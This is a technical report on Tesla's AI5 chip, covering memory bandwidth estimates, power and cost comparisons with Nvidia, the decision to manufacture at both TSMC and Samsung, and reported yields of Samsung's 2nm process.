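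### Memory bandwidth

For a large network, memory bandwidth can matter more than the computing rate. The chip's own memory is too small to hold all of the network's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), so the chip has to fetch them from the memory packages around it. A data centre can fetch a parameter once and use it for many requests, but a car or robot, with a batch size of one, may have to fetch the whole network again for every input. If the network takes up 10 GB, AI4's 224 GB/s allows at most 22 passes per second, however fast its accelerators are.

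Tom's Hardware estimated AI5's memory bandwidth from the photograph. Each package of GDDR memory, the type that graphics cards use, has 32 data pins, so 12 packages have 384. At 16 gigabits per second per pin, a typical speed for GDDR6, the total is 384 × 16 = 6,144 gigabits per second, or 768 gigabytes per second (GB/s). At 32 gigabits per second per pin, which the newer GDDR7 can reach, it is 1,536 GB/s.

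This calculation assumes that the packages contain GDDR, which the reported capacities make unlikely. A GDDR6 package holds at most 2 GB and a current GDDR7 package typically holds 2 or 3 GB, so 12 of them would provide 24 to 36 GB. To reach 72 GB, each package would have to hold 6 GB. LPDDR packages can hold that much because manufacturers stack several memory dies inside them, but they are slower per pin and can have either 32 or 64 data pins. The photograph does not show which kind Tesla used.

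| Type of memory | Data pins per package | Gigabits per second per pin | Bandwidth of 12 packages | Multiple of AI4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5 | 32 | 6.4 | 307 GB/s | 1.4 |
| LPDDR5 | 64 | 6.4 | 614 GB/s | 2.7 |
| LPDDR5X | 32 | 8.533 | 410 GB/s | 1.8 |
| LPDDR5X | 64 | 8.533 | 819 GB/s | 3.7 |
| GDDR6 | 32 | 16 | 768 GB/s | 3.4 |
| GDDR7 | 32 | 32 | 1,536 GB/s | 6.9 |

If Musk's figure of 72 GB of LPDDR5 is right and Tesla keeps the 12 packages, AI5 has between 307 and 819 GB/s of memory bandwidth, depending on the number of pins and on whether "LPDDR5" includes the faster LPDDR5X. Bandwidth grows less than the computing rate in every case in the table. A network that spends most of its time loading parameters from memory would therefore speed up by much less than tenfold, perhaps only twofold to fourfold. Tesla could reduce the problem by storing parameters in shorter number formats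 or keeping more data on the die.

Tesla reportedly had this problem with another chip, AI4.5, which was to be a modest upgrade of AI4 with about twice the memory. According to Faisal's summary of a report in The Information, Tesla switched the chip to LPDDR5X to save energy, and Musk then cancelled it because it could not move data fast enough. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Tesla has not confirmed it. AI5 may well avoid the same outcome because its 12 packages provide a wide connection, but low-power memory still trades speed for capacity and lower energy use.

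### Power and the comparison with Nvidia

凤凰网 reports that AI5 uses 250 to 800 W, depending on the application. The upper end matches the 700 to 800 W that Musk gave in 2024. A range this wide is plausible because engineers can run the same chip at a lower clock speed and voltage where cooling or battery capacity is limited, as in a robot. Doing so also slows the chip's computation, so comparisons should not pair its highest computing rate with its lowest power.

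On the October 2025 call, Musk said AI5 might offer the best performance per watt "by a factor of two or three" and the best performance per dollar by a factor of ten, but that Tesla still had to prove this by making the chip at scale. *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips as Musk claims AI5 can* (Lee, 2026) reports that he repeated the claim in August 2026, this time explicitly comparing AI5 with Nvidia and referring to use in cars and Optimus robots. TweakTown and Mujtaba also report his claim that one AI5 matches Nvidia's Hopper generation and that two match its successor, Blackwell.

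The claim about Hopper and Blackwell holds for raw computing speed if the press figures for AI5 refer to 8-bit operations. Nvidia rates the H100, a Hopper chip, at about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 4,500 trillion. One AI5 would perform 2,000 to 2,500 trillion, and a pair 4,000 to 5,000 trillion. If AI5's 8-bit rate is nearer 1,220 trillion, one chip would reach about 60 per cent of the H100's rate.

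The H100's memory bandwidth, however, is 3,350 GB/s, more than twice the highest estimate for AI5 and four times the highest LPDDR estimate. AI5 would therefore be considerably slower at running a large language model, which depends heavily on bandwidth. Musk said Tesla's own networks were less than 10 per cent of the size of Grok, the chatbot model of his company xAI, so AI5 may compare better on the work Tesla designed it for.

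The claim about performance per watt depends mostly on how much power within its range AI5 needs to reach full speed. At 800 W, 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS would be about 3 TOPS per watt, roughly the same as an H100 at its 700 W limit. At 250 W it would be 8 to 10 TOPS per watt, about three times the H100's figure and twice the B200's. Musk's "two or three" times is therefore close to the best case. For a robot, the fairer comparison is with Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer that draws up to 130 W. Nvidia advertises it at 2,070 TOPS, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros. For ordinary 8-bit work, Thor manages about 517 TOPS, or 4 per watt, and AI5 would at best deliver roughly twice as much per watt.

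Nvidia's chips are also improving while Tesla prepares AI5 for production. 凤凰网 reports that Nvidia's Rubin is already shipping, and Rubin's 8-bit processing rate is at least seven times the highest figure the press has reported for AI5. Teslarati's *Tesla shares AI5 chip’s ambitious production roadmap details* quotes Musk as saying in October 2025, "We're not about to replace NVIDIA." Tesla's data centres already use AI4 and Nvidia hardware together.

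The tenfold cost advantage is the hardest claim to check, because Tesla has not said what an AI5 costs. Much of the advantage may come from comparing Tesla's manufacturing cost with Nvidia's selling price. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so its customers pay about four times what its products cost to make. Tesla avoids that margin by designing its own chip. The smaller die and cheaper memory could plausibly account for the remaining factor of two and a half. But Tesla also has to pay for the design, masks and software, and it can recover those costs only from the chips it uses itself. The real cost of each AI5 will therefore depend heavily on how many Tesla makes.

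## October 2025: Tesla decides to make AI5 at two foundries

In the summer of 2025, Tesla still planned to have TSMC make AI5 and Samsung make its successor, AI6. Musk changed the plan on the results call of 22 October, when a shareholder asked why he trusted Samsung to deliver AI6 on time and with better yields and costs than TSMC. According to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Musk praised Samsung's work on AI4, then corrected his earlier statements. He said Tesla would "focus both TSMC and Samsung initially on AI5", with TSMC making its chips in Arizona and Samsung in Texas. He did not compare the two companies on yield or cost.

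His main reason was volume. Tesla's "explicit goal" was to have more AI5 chips than its cars and robots needed, because it could always put the surplus in its data centres. On the same call he said that Tesla was making a couple of million cars a year and would build a production line for a million Optimus robots a year. Surplus custom chips are normally worthless, since no other company can use them. Because Tesla can use them in its own data centres, it can order from two foundries before it knows how many robots it will sell. But surplus chips still need boards, networking and power, and AI5's memory bandwidth is far below that of Nvidia's data-centre chips, so they would suit some jobs much better than others.

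Musk also said that Samsung's factory had "slightly more advanced equipment" than TSMC's. Tom's Hardware's *Musk says Samsung's Texas fab outclasses TSMC's US-based fabs* agreed but argued that the difference mattered little for AI5. TSMC equipped its first Arizona building for 5nm and 4nm chips between 2020 and 2024, while Samsung was still installing tools at Taylor. Samsung's lithography machines there are probably a newer model that exposes up to 220 wafers an hour instead of 160. But exposure is only one of many steps, so Tom's Hardware expected the newer machines to shorten a wafer's total time in the fab by 5 to 10 per cent at best. It also suggested that Tesla could use AI5 to work out the problems at Taylor before Samsung starts on AI6 there, a motive Musk did not mention on the call.

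On 4 November Musk wrote on X that Tesla would have samples and perhaps a small number of AI5 units in 2026, but that high-volume production would come only in 2027, as TrendForce's *Musk Signals Tesla AI5 Mass Production Delay to 2027* (2025) reported. In July he had hoped for the end of 2026. He also wrote in November that the two versions of AI5 would differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently", but that the goal was for Tesla's AI software to work identically on both. Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made* noted that he did not explain how the hardware would differ.

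### One logic design, two layouts

The two versions can share everything engineers decide before the layout. Both can start from the same code in the hardware description language, because it contains no transistor sizes. Most of the verification tests also apply to both. Arm usually supplies its processor cores as code, which a customer can turn into a layout for any process.

The software interface can stay the same too. It consists of the instructions the accelerators accept, the addresses programs use to reach each block, and the rules for rounding numbers. If these match, Tesla can compile a neural network once and run it on either version.

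The versions begin to differ once design software picks the standard cells, because each foundry has its own library. TSMC's 3nm transistors are FinFETs, in which current flows through thin vertical fins. A designer makes a FinFET stronger by adding a whole fin. Samsung's 2nm transistors carry current through stacked horizontal sheets, whose width a designer can adjust. The cells therefore differ in height, speed and power use, and the software may choose a different combination of gates for the same logic.

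An accelerator keeps the numbers it is working on in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory that typically uses six transistors per bit. A chip has so many of these cells that the foundry draws them by hand to pack them more tightly than its ordinary rules allow. The foundry also supplies software that assembles the cells into blocks. A TSMC cell on the N3E process measures 0.021 square micrometres, so 100 MB of SRAM takes about 17 square mm for the cells alone. Samsung's blocks have different dimensions, so engineers have to rearrange the chip's floorplan around them. The blocks may also take longer to return data. If a read no longer fits within one clock cycle, the team must lower the clock speed or change the shared logic to allow another cycle.

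The circuits that connect the chip to its memory packages and to PCIe links are even harder to move. They are partly analogue, so they work with exact voltages as well as ones and zeros. Each pin on an LPDDR5 connection sends up to 6.4 billion bits a second across a circuit board, and the receiving circuit has to sample each bit at the right instant. Software cannot generate such a circuit from code. Specialist suppliers design it for one process, make test chips and sell the finished layout as a block. Tesla therefore needs a different block for each foundry, as it does for clock generators and temperature sensors. If Tesla wants both versions to fit the same module, the two dies also need their connections in compatible positions.

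Placement and routing then start over. Each foundry has its own wire widths, spacings and number of metal layers, and thinner wires have more electrical resistance, which delays signals. A signal that arrives on time in an older process can therefore arrive too late in a newer one. In an invented example, a signal has 500 picoseconds to pass through 20 gates. On one process, each gate takes 20 picoseconds and the wires add 80, for a total of 480. On the other, each gate takes only 18 picoseconds but the wires add 150, so the total is 510 and the signal is late. Engineers have to find and fix such paths in each version of the chip.

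The signoff checks also have to run twice, once against each foundry's rules and models. Each foundry makes its own masks, which the other can't use because the layers and the corrections for blurred light differ. Each version also needs its own test programme and qualification. AEC-Q100, the car industry's standard for qualifying chips, calls for new tests even when a manufacturer moves an unchanged chip to another factory.

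The two versions should thus look only "slightly different" to a programmer, though they are physically separate chips whose layouts have almost nothing in common. Musk's phrase about the foundries translating the design also seems to be fairly literal. In most projects the designer does much of this work using the foundry's files, but for AI5, Samsung has been adapting Tesla's design to its own process, according to IT之家's *称三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，将采用2nm工艺在得州工厂量产* (2026). In a LinkedIn post quoted by Tom's Hardware, James Kim of Samsung wrote of collaborating with Tesla engineers in Palo Alto and Austin "over the past several months".

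### The TSMC version

Most reports say TSMC is making its version on a 3nm-class process, but they disagree about which one. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes TSMC's first 3nm process, N3B, as having yield problems and costing too much for its density. TSMC followed it with N3E, which needs far fewer layers of extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the most expensive kind. N3P is a later refinement of N3E with slightly smaller features.

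According to TrendForce, the Korean outlet The Bell reported that AI5 would use TSMC's N3E process. TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Taps TSMC’s 3nm for HW5 Chip* instead names N3P, citing a rumour relayed by the website Notebookcheck. Neither claim is supported by a document or a named source. The difference matters little in practice, because TSMC made N3P compatible with N3E's design rules so that customers could move between them without starting a new layout.

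Other sources differed more widely. In October 2025 Tom's Hardware guessed that Tesla would use a 5nm automotive process at TSMC and a 4nm one at Samsung, since TSMC would not be ready to make 3nm chips in Arizona in time. Shaik (2026), in *Elon Musk thanks Samsung for making first Tesla AI5 chip*, reported that both versions were 3nm. By July 2026 Jin (2026), in *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC*, was reporting 3nm FinFETs at TSMC and 2nm gate-all-around transistors at Samsung, and the roadmap slides of November 2026 list the same nodes. This pairing is the best supported, though Tesla has not named TSMC's exact process.

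Jin also named a third company in the project, Global Unichip Corporation (GUC) of Taiwan. GUC turns customers' designs into layouts and arranges production at TSMC, its only foundry and its largest shareholder, with 34.84 per cent. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that GUC and TSMC have been developing AI5 together. GUC's role is likely but unconfirmed, as neither Tesla nor GUC responded to the reports. If the reports are correct, Tesla has relied on a TSMC affiliate for one version and on Samsung's own engineers for the other, which would have spared its chip team from doing two layouts at once. Samsung's version reached tape-out about a quarter later than TSMC's.

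The Arizona location is less certain than Musk made it sound. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware expected TSMC's second Arizona building, the first there that can make 3nm chips, to start ramping up production only in the second half of 2027. A wafer takes months to finish, so Arizona was unlikely to supply AI5 in quantity before 2028. To reach volume production in mid-2027, TSMC would have to make the first chips in Taiwan. In July 2025, Tesla had planned to start there and move to Arizona later.

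### What a second version costs

Tesla has not disclosed what it is paying for the second version. International Business Strategies, a consultancy, has estimated the full cost of designing a chip at about $590 million on a 3nm process and $725 million on a 2nm process. These totals include architecture, software and verification, most of which Tesla has to pay for only once. Verification can take up 70 per cent of a project's effort. If it accounts for the same share of the cost, everything else comes to about $220 million at 2nm, including some work that both versions share. A second set of masks adds tens of millions of dollars, and a major correction would require another set. A reasonable guess for the cost of the second version is therefore $150 million to $300 million.

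Whether that is expensive depends on how many chips Samsung makes. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 165 AI5 dies, but roughly 30 are lost at the round edge, leaving about 130. At the $20,000 to $30,000 that Futurum Group gives for an advanced wafer, each die costs $150 to $230 before accounting for faulty dies.

| Chips that Samsung makes | Share of a $200 million second version per chip | Compared with the cost of the die |
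|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $100 | About half |
| 10 million | $20 | About a tenth |

At one chip per robot, Musk's planned Optimus line would take two years at full speed to use 2 million chips. At that scale, the second version is hard to justify on manufacturing cost alone. It makes sense if Tesla expects to need many millions of chips or if running out would cost far more than $200 million.

### What Tesla gets for the money

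A November 2025 Tom's Hardware article gave three reasons for using two foundries. If one has poor yields or too little capacity, the other can make up for it. No single American factory was likely to offer Tesla enough volume without risk. Tesla can also negotiate better prices when two suppliers want its orders. In *Samsung Foundry tapes out Tesla's AI5 chip, cleared for its 2nm line*, Juurikas (2026) adds that a second foundry protects Tesla against a factory outage or a geopolitical crisis. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, for example, Tesla would still have Samsung's version.

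A second foundry would protect Tesla's supply only after a delay. If TSMC's supply failed, Samsung could not finish TSMC's wafers and would have to start its own version from bare silicon. The first replacements would arrive after four to six months, and only if Samsung had room on its line. The surplus of finished chips that Musk wants could also cover that gap. Tesla could instead have guarded against a local disaster without a second layout by using TSMC's factories in both Taiwan and Arizona, but it would still have depended on TSMC's decisions about which customers to serve first.

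That dependence turned out to be the greater danger. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues reported that customers were already using all of TSMC's 3nm capacity, and that TSMC could not build enough to meet demand over the next two years. They expected AI chips for data centres and related hardware to take 86 per cent of its 3nm output in 2027. They thought the shortage might push customers towards other foundries, and cited Tesla as one of Samsung's recent successes.

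Tesla would need only a small part of this capacity. At 130 dies per wafer and an assumed yield of 70 per cent, a million AI5 chips take about 11,000 wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphone chips account for 437,000 of TSMC's 3nm wafers in 2026, less than half of the total, so a million AI5 chips would need about 1 per cent of the year's output. But Tesla would compete for those wafers with other customers, many of whom buy more and pay more.

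Cailian Press (2026), in *特斯拉AI5芯片难在明年量产*, reported in November that AI5 was unlikely to reach volume production in 2027. Its anonymous supply-chain sources said that GUC was giving its limited 3nm allocation first to Google and Microsoft, whose orders are steadier and more profitable. Their account covers only the chips that Tesla gets through GUC, but it fits what Chiam and colleagues found about TSMC's capacity. It also makes the October 2025 decision look better than it did at the time, because if Tesla had chosen TSMC alone, it would have had no other source of AI5 in 2027.

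The shortage also weakens the argument about bargaining power. A foundry that can sell every wafer has little reason to offer Tesla a discount. Tesla has more influence with Samsung, which needs customers for Taylor, but Tesla had signed its $16.5 billion contract with Samsung three months before announcing the change. Extra capacity is the strongest reason for the second version.

### Keeping the two versions alike

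Tesla's goal of identical software behaviour is realistic, at least for the results of calculations. Two digital circuits that carry out the same logic give exactly the same output for the same input, provided all their signals arrive on time. A neural network that recognises a pedestrian in an image on the TSMC version will also do so on Samsung's.

Speed, power and heat are harder to match. Tom's Hardware argued in October 2025 that making one chip on both a 5nm process and Samsung's 2nm process made little sense, because the two versions would differ in all three. Tesla has chosen nodes that are closer together, but the difficulty remains. A hot chip may have to slow down, and in a car a correct answer that comes too late can be dangerous. The simplest remedy is to set one clock speed and one power limit that both versions can meet in the worst conditions. Tesla would then give up any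 extra speed from the better version, although that version could still run cooler.

The testing also lasts much longer than the design work. Cars stay on the road for well over a decade, and Tesla updates their driving software throughout that time, so it would have to test each release on both versions. If it finds a fault in one version's memory circuits, it may need separate firmware for that version. Hardware 3 has two chips that compare their driving plans. If a future computer did the same with one AI5 from each foundry, small differences in timing could create needless disagreements. Tesla can avoid this by pairing chips from the same foundry.

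Having two versions is also safer, because a manufacturing flaw or layout error at one foundry would affect only part of the fleet, and Tesla could keep using the other version in production while it dealt with the fault. An error in the shared code would still affect every chip.

### Apple's A9

Apple did something similar in 2015 with the A9, the processor in the iPhone 6s and 6s Plus. Samsung made one version on its 14nm process and TSMC made the other on its 16nm process. Chipworks, a company that took chips apart for analysis, measured Samsung's die at 96 square mm and TSMC's at 104.5, about 9 per cent larger. Buyers could not choose which version they got.

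Some owners then ran Geekbench, a test program that keeps the processor busy until the battery is empty. In widely shared results, phones with TSMC's chip lasted about eight hours and phones with Samsung's about six. Apple replied that such tests were misleading because nobody uses a phone that way, and that battery life differed by only 2 to 3 per cent in its own tests and customer data.

Both results can be right. In ordinary use the processor is idle much of the time, and the screen and radios consume most of the energy. If the processor uses a tenth of the phone's energy and one version needs 30 per cent more for the same work, the whole phone uses 3 per cent more. The owners' tests involved few phones, and chips from a single foundry also vary, so the two-hour gap is a poor measure of the average difference. Still, the chip with the smaller die and the smaller process number did worse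 in those tests, so Samsung's 2nm process does not guarantee that its version of AI5 will be the more efficient one.

The A9 shows that a company can sell two versions of a complex chip in one product without its software behaving differently. The comparison is less reassuring about power, because Samsung and TSMC both used FinFETs for the A9, whereas the two versions of AI5 have different types of transistor. AI5 will also spend more of its time under heavy load, like the load on the A9 in the Geekbench test, because a car or robot has to process camera images continuously.

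The effect would depend on the product. At 250 W, the bottom of AI5's reported power range, a 20 per cent difference is 50 W. An electric car uses about 15,000 W at motorway speed, so its driver would not notice the difference, but a robot might lose some working time. Tesla said in 2022 that its Optimus prototype had a 2.3 kWh battery and used about 500 W when walking, which is enough for roughly 4 hours 35 minutes of walking. An extra 50 W would shorten that by about 25 minutes.

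Apple could also recover the cost much more easily. It sold more than 13 million of the new iPhones in the first three days. Musk's planned Optimus line, at one AI5 chip per robot, would take several years to use that many chips. Even so, Apple gave its next processor, the A10, to TSMC alone. Tesla may also be moving to one foundry per chip. Musk wrote in November 2025 that AI6 would use the same two fabs as AI5, but by April 2026, according to Shaik, Tesla had assigned AI6 to Samsung and a separate chip, AI6.5, to TSMC.

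## 2022 to 2026: Samsung's 2nm process and its yield

Samsung's version of AI5 uses gate-all-around transistors, while TSMC's uses the older FinFET design. In June 2022, Samsung became the first company to put gate-all-around chips into production, but by most accounts it has struggled to make enough of them without defects. AI5's yield will largely determine what each chip costs and how soon Tesla has enough of them.

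### From fins to sheets

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. Current flows from its source terminal to its drain terminal through a short piece of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, is separated from the channel by a very thin insulator. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that draws charge into the channel and lets current flow. Without that voltage, the channel should block the current, but a little always leaks through.

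Leakage grew as engineers shortened the channel, because the drain's electric field then reached into the channel and weakened the gate's control over it. Chipmakers reduce this leakage by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In the flat transistors they used until the early 2010s, the gate touches only the top of the channel. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate covers its top and both sides, but the bottom still joins the wafer. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of several thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one.

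Better control lets the transistor switch at a lower voltage. The energy used each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage, so a cut from 0.75 to 0.70 volts, for example, saves about 13 per cent.

Samsung (2022) chose wide sheets over the narrower "nanowires" that other researchers had tried, because a wider channel carries more current. The current depends roughly on how much of the channel's surface the gate touches, and designers can adjust this more finely by changing the width of the sheets than by adding whole fins. For a fin 50 nm tall and 6 nm thick, the gate touches 106 nm of the cross-section's perimeter, so a designer can have 106, 212 or 318 nm by using one, two or three fins, but nothing in between. Three sheets, each 20 nm wide and 5 nm thick, provide 150 nm, and widening them to 30 nm provides 210 nm. Designers can therefore use wide sheets on the slowest signal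 paths and narrow ones elsewhere to save power.

The sheets are harder to make than fins. In outline, the fab works as follows:

1. It grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer.
2. It etches this stack into narrow strips and lays a temporary gate across them.
3. It grows the source and drain at the two ends of each channel.
4. It removes the temporary gate and dissolves the silicon-germanium with a chemical that barely affects silicon. The silicon sheets now hang between the source and drain.
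5. It coats every sheet with insulator and fills the remaining space with the metal of the permanent gate.

The gaps between the sheets are about 10 nm high. A trace of silicon-germanium or an unfilled gap can ruin a transistor. Inspection machines scan from above, so they have difficulty detecting a flaw under a sheet.

### What the 2nm generation gains

Samsung claimed that its first 3nm process offered up to 45 per cent less power, 23 per cent more speed and 16 per cent less area than its 5nm process, which used fins. Its claims for SF2, the first 2nm process, are smaller. Samsung (2023) said SF2 offers 12 per cent more performance, 25 per cent better power efficiency and 5 per cent less area than its 3nm process SF3. The performance and efficiency gains are alternatives, because the first applies at the same power and the second at the same clock frequency, according to Tom's Hardware's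 *Samsung Shares Plans for 2nm and 1.4nm Chips*.

Samsung was claiming smaller improvements by the time SF2 reached mass production. Its report for the third quarter of 2025, which TweakTown's *Samsung announces 2nm GAA process has 5% more perf* quotes, gave improvements of 5 per cent in performance, 8 per cent in power efficiency and 5 per cent in area, again compared with SF3, the second-generation 3nm process. These figures are probably a better guide than the earlier ones, which Samsung gave two years before production. A chip that used 250 W on SF3 would use about 231 W on SF2 by the later figures, compared with 200 W by the 2023 figures.

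A Samsung spokesperson told AnandTech that SF2 was a refined version of SF3P, a planned improvement to the 3nm process (*Samsung Foundry Unveils Updated Roadmap*). This history helps explain why the step to SF2 was small, since in engineering terms SF2 is closer to a third version of 3nm than to a new generation.

### From mining chips to phones

Samsung's first 3nm customers made cryptocurrency-mining chips, which SamMobile (2024) described as relatively simple. A mining chip repeats one small circuit many times and can use a small die, so it suits an immature process. The next product was a watch processor, the Exynos W1000. TechInsights' *Samsung SF3 (2nd Gen 3nm GAA) in Exynos W1000 Processor Confirmed* found the stacked sheets in it with an electron microscope.

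Samsung did not use its 3nm process in a smartphone until 2025, three years after production began. The first phone processor made on it was the Exynos 2500, according to TechInsights' *Samsung Foundry Challenges Limit Exynos 2500 to Flip 7* (2025). AleksandarK had earlier relayed rumours of a 20 per cent yield on SF3, against a target of 70 per cent, in *Samsung's Second-Gen 3 nm GAA Process Shows 20% Yields, Missing Production Goals*.

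The first 2nm product was another phone processor, the Exynos 2600. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Starts Exynos 2600 Mass Production, Yield Estimated to Reach 50%* (2025), Samsung began feeding wafers into the line in September 2025. The chip went on sale in early 2026 in some models of the Galaxy S26. TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* (2026) examined a die from one of those phones and confirmed both the SF2 process and the stacked sheets. None of these Samsung chips is as large as AI5, which matters a great deal for yield.

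### Which 2nm process AI5 uses

James Kim of Samsung wrote in July 2026 that AI5 would use "our latest 2nm process", without naming a variant, and neither Samsung nor Tesla has named one since. By then Samsung had announced six, which SamMobile (2026) listed:

- SF2 is the first generation, which Samsung uses for the Exynos 2600.
- SF2P is the second generation. Samsung put mobile chips on it into mass production in 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*.
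- SF2P+ is the third generation, due in 2027 or 2028.
- SF2X is for AI and other high-performance computing.
- SF2A is for cars. Samsung announced it in 2024 but left it out of its 2026 roadmap.
- SF2Z moves the power wiring to the back of the chip.

SF2P seems the most likely version for AI5. Wccftech reported that Samsung was steering its design partners from SF2 towards SF2P, so starting a large new chip on SF2 at that time would have been odd. 鲍's *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* lists SF2P's advantages over SF2 as 12 per cent more performance, 25 per cent less power and 8 per cent less area. Samsung gave the same performance and power figures in 2023 for SF2 over SF3, so someone may have confused the two comparisons.

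The main evidence for another variant is an August 2026 report by Tom's Hardware, *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, that Samsung would install SF2P+ at its Taylor factory, where it plans to make AI5. The difference may be modest for Tesla's engineers, because circuit blocks would remain compatible across SF2P, SF2P+ and SF2X, according to a Samsung executive quoted by fnnews (2026).

TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet The Bell, reported that AI6 would use SF2P. Longport's *Samsung Advances Leading-Edge Process Technology* describes a version called SF2T that Samsung is tailoring for AI6, which could be a customised form of SF2P. These reports do not establish which version AI5 uses, and there is no evidence that it uses SF2T.

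### Yield reports in 2025

Samsung has not published a yield for its 2nm process. The available figures come from analysts and unnamed industry sources, usually through the Korean press.

The earliest yield estimates were for trial wafers of the Exynos 2600. In February 2025 The Bell's sources put the yield at more than 30 per cent, which they considered better than expected, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Achieves 30%+ Yield in SF2 Test Production* (2025). In September The Bell raised its estimate to 50 per cent, but cautioned that this used a phone processor as its benchmark and that real yields would vary with die size. Later reports mostly omitted this caution.

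By late November, the newspaper Chosun Daily was estimating the yield at 55 to 60 per cent, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Hits 55–60% 2nm Yields* (2025), which did not name a chip. Other estimates for the same period were much lower. The Korean outlet DealSite, also summarised by TrendForce, reported that Samsung hoped to reach about 50 per cent before trial production of AI6 in 2026, which suggests that its yield was not yet that high. After Samsung introduced the Exynos 2600, the investment firm KeyBank put the yield below 40 per cent, according to Wccftech. SamMobile (2026) later gave a figure of about 20 per cent for the second half of 2025.

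These estimates range from 20 to 60 per cent for roughly the same six months. Yield can rise quickly in a new process, but it does not swing back and forth between those values. The sources were probably describing different chips or counting working dies at different stages, though they may not have had good information.

### The first half of 2026 and the AI6 delay

In March 2026 the Korea Economic Daily reported that the yield had reached a peak of more than 60 per cent, according to Longport. The average yield could be well below that peak. SamMobile noted that Samsung might have passed 60 per cent only for some chips.

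Two weeks later a less favourable Korean report put the yield at 55 per cent, short of a 60 per cent threshold for mass production. Dataconomy added that only about 40 per cent of the chips remained after packaging losses and binning, in which the manufacturer sorts chips by speed and power. It quoted an insider who described the process as "still a long way from a stable mass production phase". Yield figures for the same wafer can differ depending on whether they count every die that passes an electrical test or only those good enough to sell.

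In the same period, reports emerged that AI6 was about six months late. Electrek's *Samsung’s Texas fab enters production for Tesla’s AI5 chip on 2nm* attributes the delay to Samsung's 2nm yield and puts mass production in the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Tom's Hardware, in its August review of Samsung's factories, gives a similar delay but ties it to a late engineering run on the 2nm line, in which engineers use a small batch of wafers to test a design or process.

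Both accounts could be right, because a foundry that is still reducing defects may postpone a customer's test wafers. But a late design, a full production line or missing equipment can also delay a run. The evidence for the delay is stronger than the evidence for its cause, and neither Tesla nor Samsung has confirmed that yield was responsible. If it was, AI5 faces the same risk with less time to spare, since Tesla wants the chip in volume by the middle of 2027.

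### July 2026: the 60 per cent assumption

When Kim disclosed in July that AI5 would use 2nm, Nam wrote that the choice supported "the market assumption" that Samsung's yield had exceeded 60 per cent. Electrek repeated the assumption and said the process becomes viable for a large customer such as Tesla at roughly 60 per cent.

The choice of process is weak evidence for this. Because a layout fits only one process, Tesla and Samsung must have settled on 2nm months before the tape-out, when yield estimates disagreed widely, and they may have relied on a forecast. Samsung also had its own reason to prefer 2nm, because it was equipping its Taylor plant for it. Samsung had only just taped out its 2nm version of AI5, so a yield that people in the market were already assuming almost certainly came from other chips.

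### August to December 2026

Tom's Hardware still put the yield near 55 per cent in August and considered that too low for Samsung to run its advanced processes at a profit. On 28 September the Korean outlet ChosunBiz, as summarised by 鲍, published the most complete series of SF2 yields so far: about 30 per cent in mid-2025, in the fifties in January 2026, about 55 in August and close to 60 by the time of the report. The August figure matches Tom's Hardware's, but both may come from the same sources.

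ChosunBiz also reported that Samsung's engineers had turned their attention to power and heat. Some tests had found that the Exynos 2600 used more power than Qualcomm's latest phone processor for the same task, even though Samsung had fitted its package with a copper block that cuts thermal resistance by 30 per cent. A die can have no broken circuits and still leak too much current to meet its power limit. If Tesla sets a strict limit for AI5, some working dies will fail it, and the share of dies Tesla can use will be lower than the yield reported in the press.

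No later report gives a new figure. In October, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) said Samsung still had to achieve competitive yields and stable output at Taylor. Samsung makes the Exynos 2600 at Hwaseong in South Korea, so the yield will not necessarily be the same in Texas, where Samsung has to tune the process again on new machines. The published yield series is for SF2, so it does not cover AI5's variant if the chip uses SF2P or SF2P+.

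Customers' decisions provide some indirect evidence about the yield. *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* (Wang, 2026) reported that in September the two companies were expanding their talks about 2nm production but had not settled the yield, price or process changes. On Samsung's October results call, Kang Seok-chae, a vice-president in its foundry division, said it had won 2nm orders from large cloud companies in two successive quarters, as 권 reported. Kang expected it to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025. By 2 December Amazon and Google were also reportedly considering Samsung, according to *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026).

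Such customers can see Samsung's confidential test data, so their orders are better evidence of its yield than rumours are. But they have few alternatives. 鲍 reports that people in the industry believe TSMC's 2nm capacity is booked until 2028, and a company that cannot get wafers from TSMC may accept a poor yield from Samsung if the price is low enough.

### Illustration: what 60 per cent could mean for AI5

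Engineers usually start from the density of defects, which is the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. Suppose that flaws fall on the wafer at random. Let *A* be the area of a die and *D* the defect density, so that an average die has *A* × *D* flaws. Now divide the die into *n* tiny squares. Each has a chance of about *AD*/*n* of containing a flaw, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *AD*/*n*)ⁿ. As *n* grows, this approaches

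*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *Y* is the yield. A large die has a lower yield than a small one for the same reason that a large umbrella catches more raindrops.

AI5's die is about 429 square mm, or 4.29 square cm. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies of area *A* on a wafer of diameter *d* is π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*), which gives about 132 for AI5 on a 300 mm wafer.

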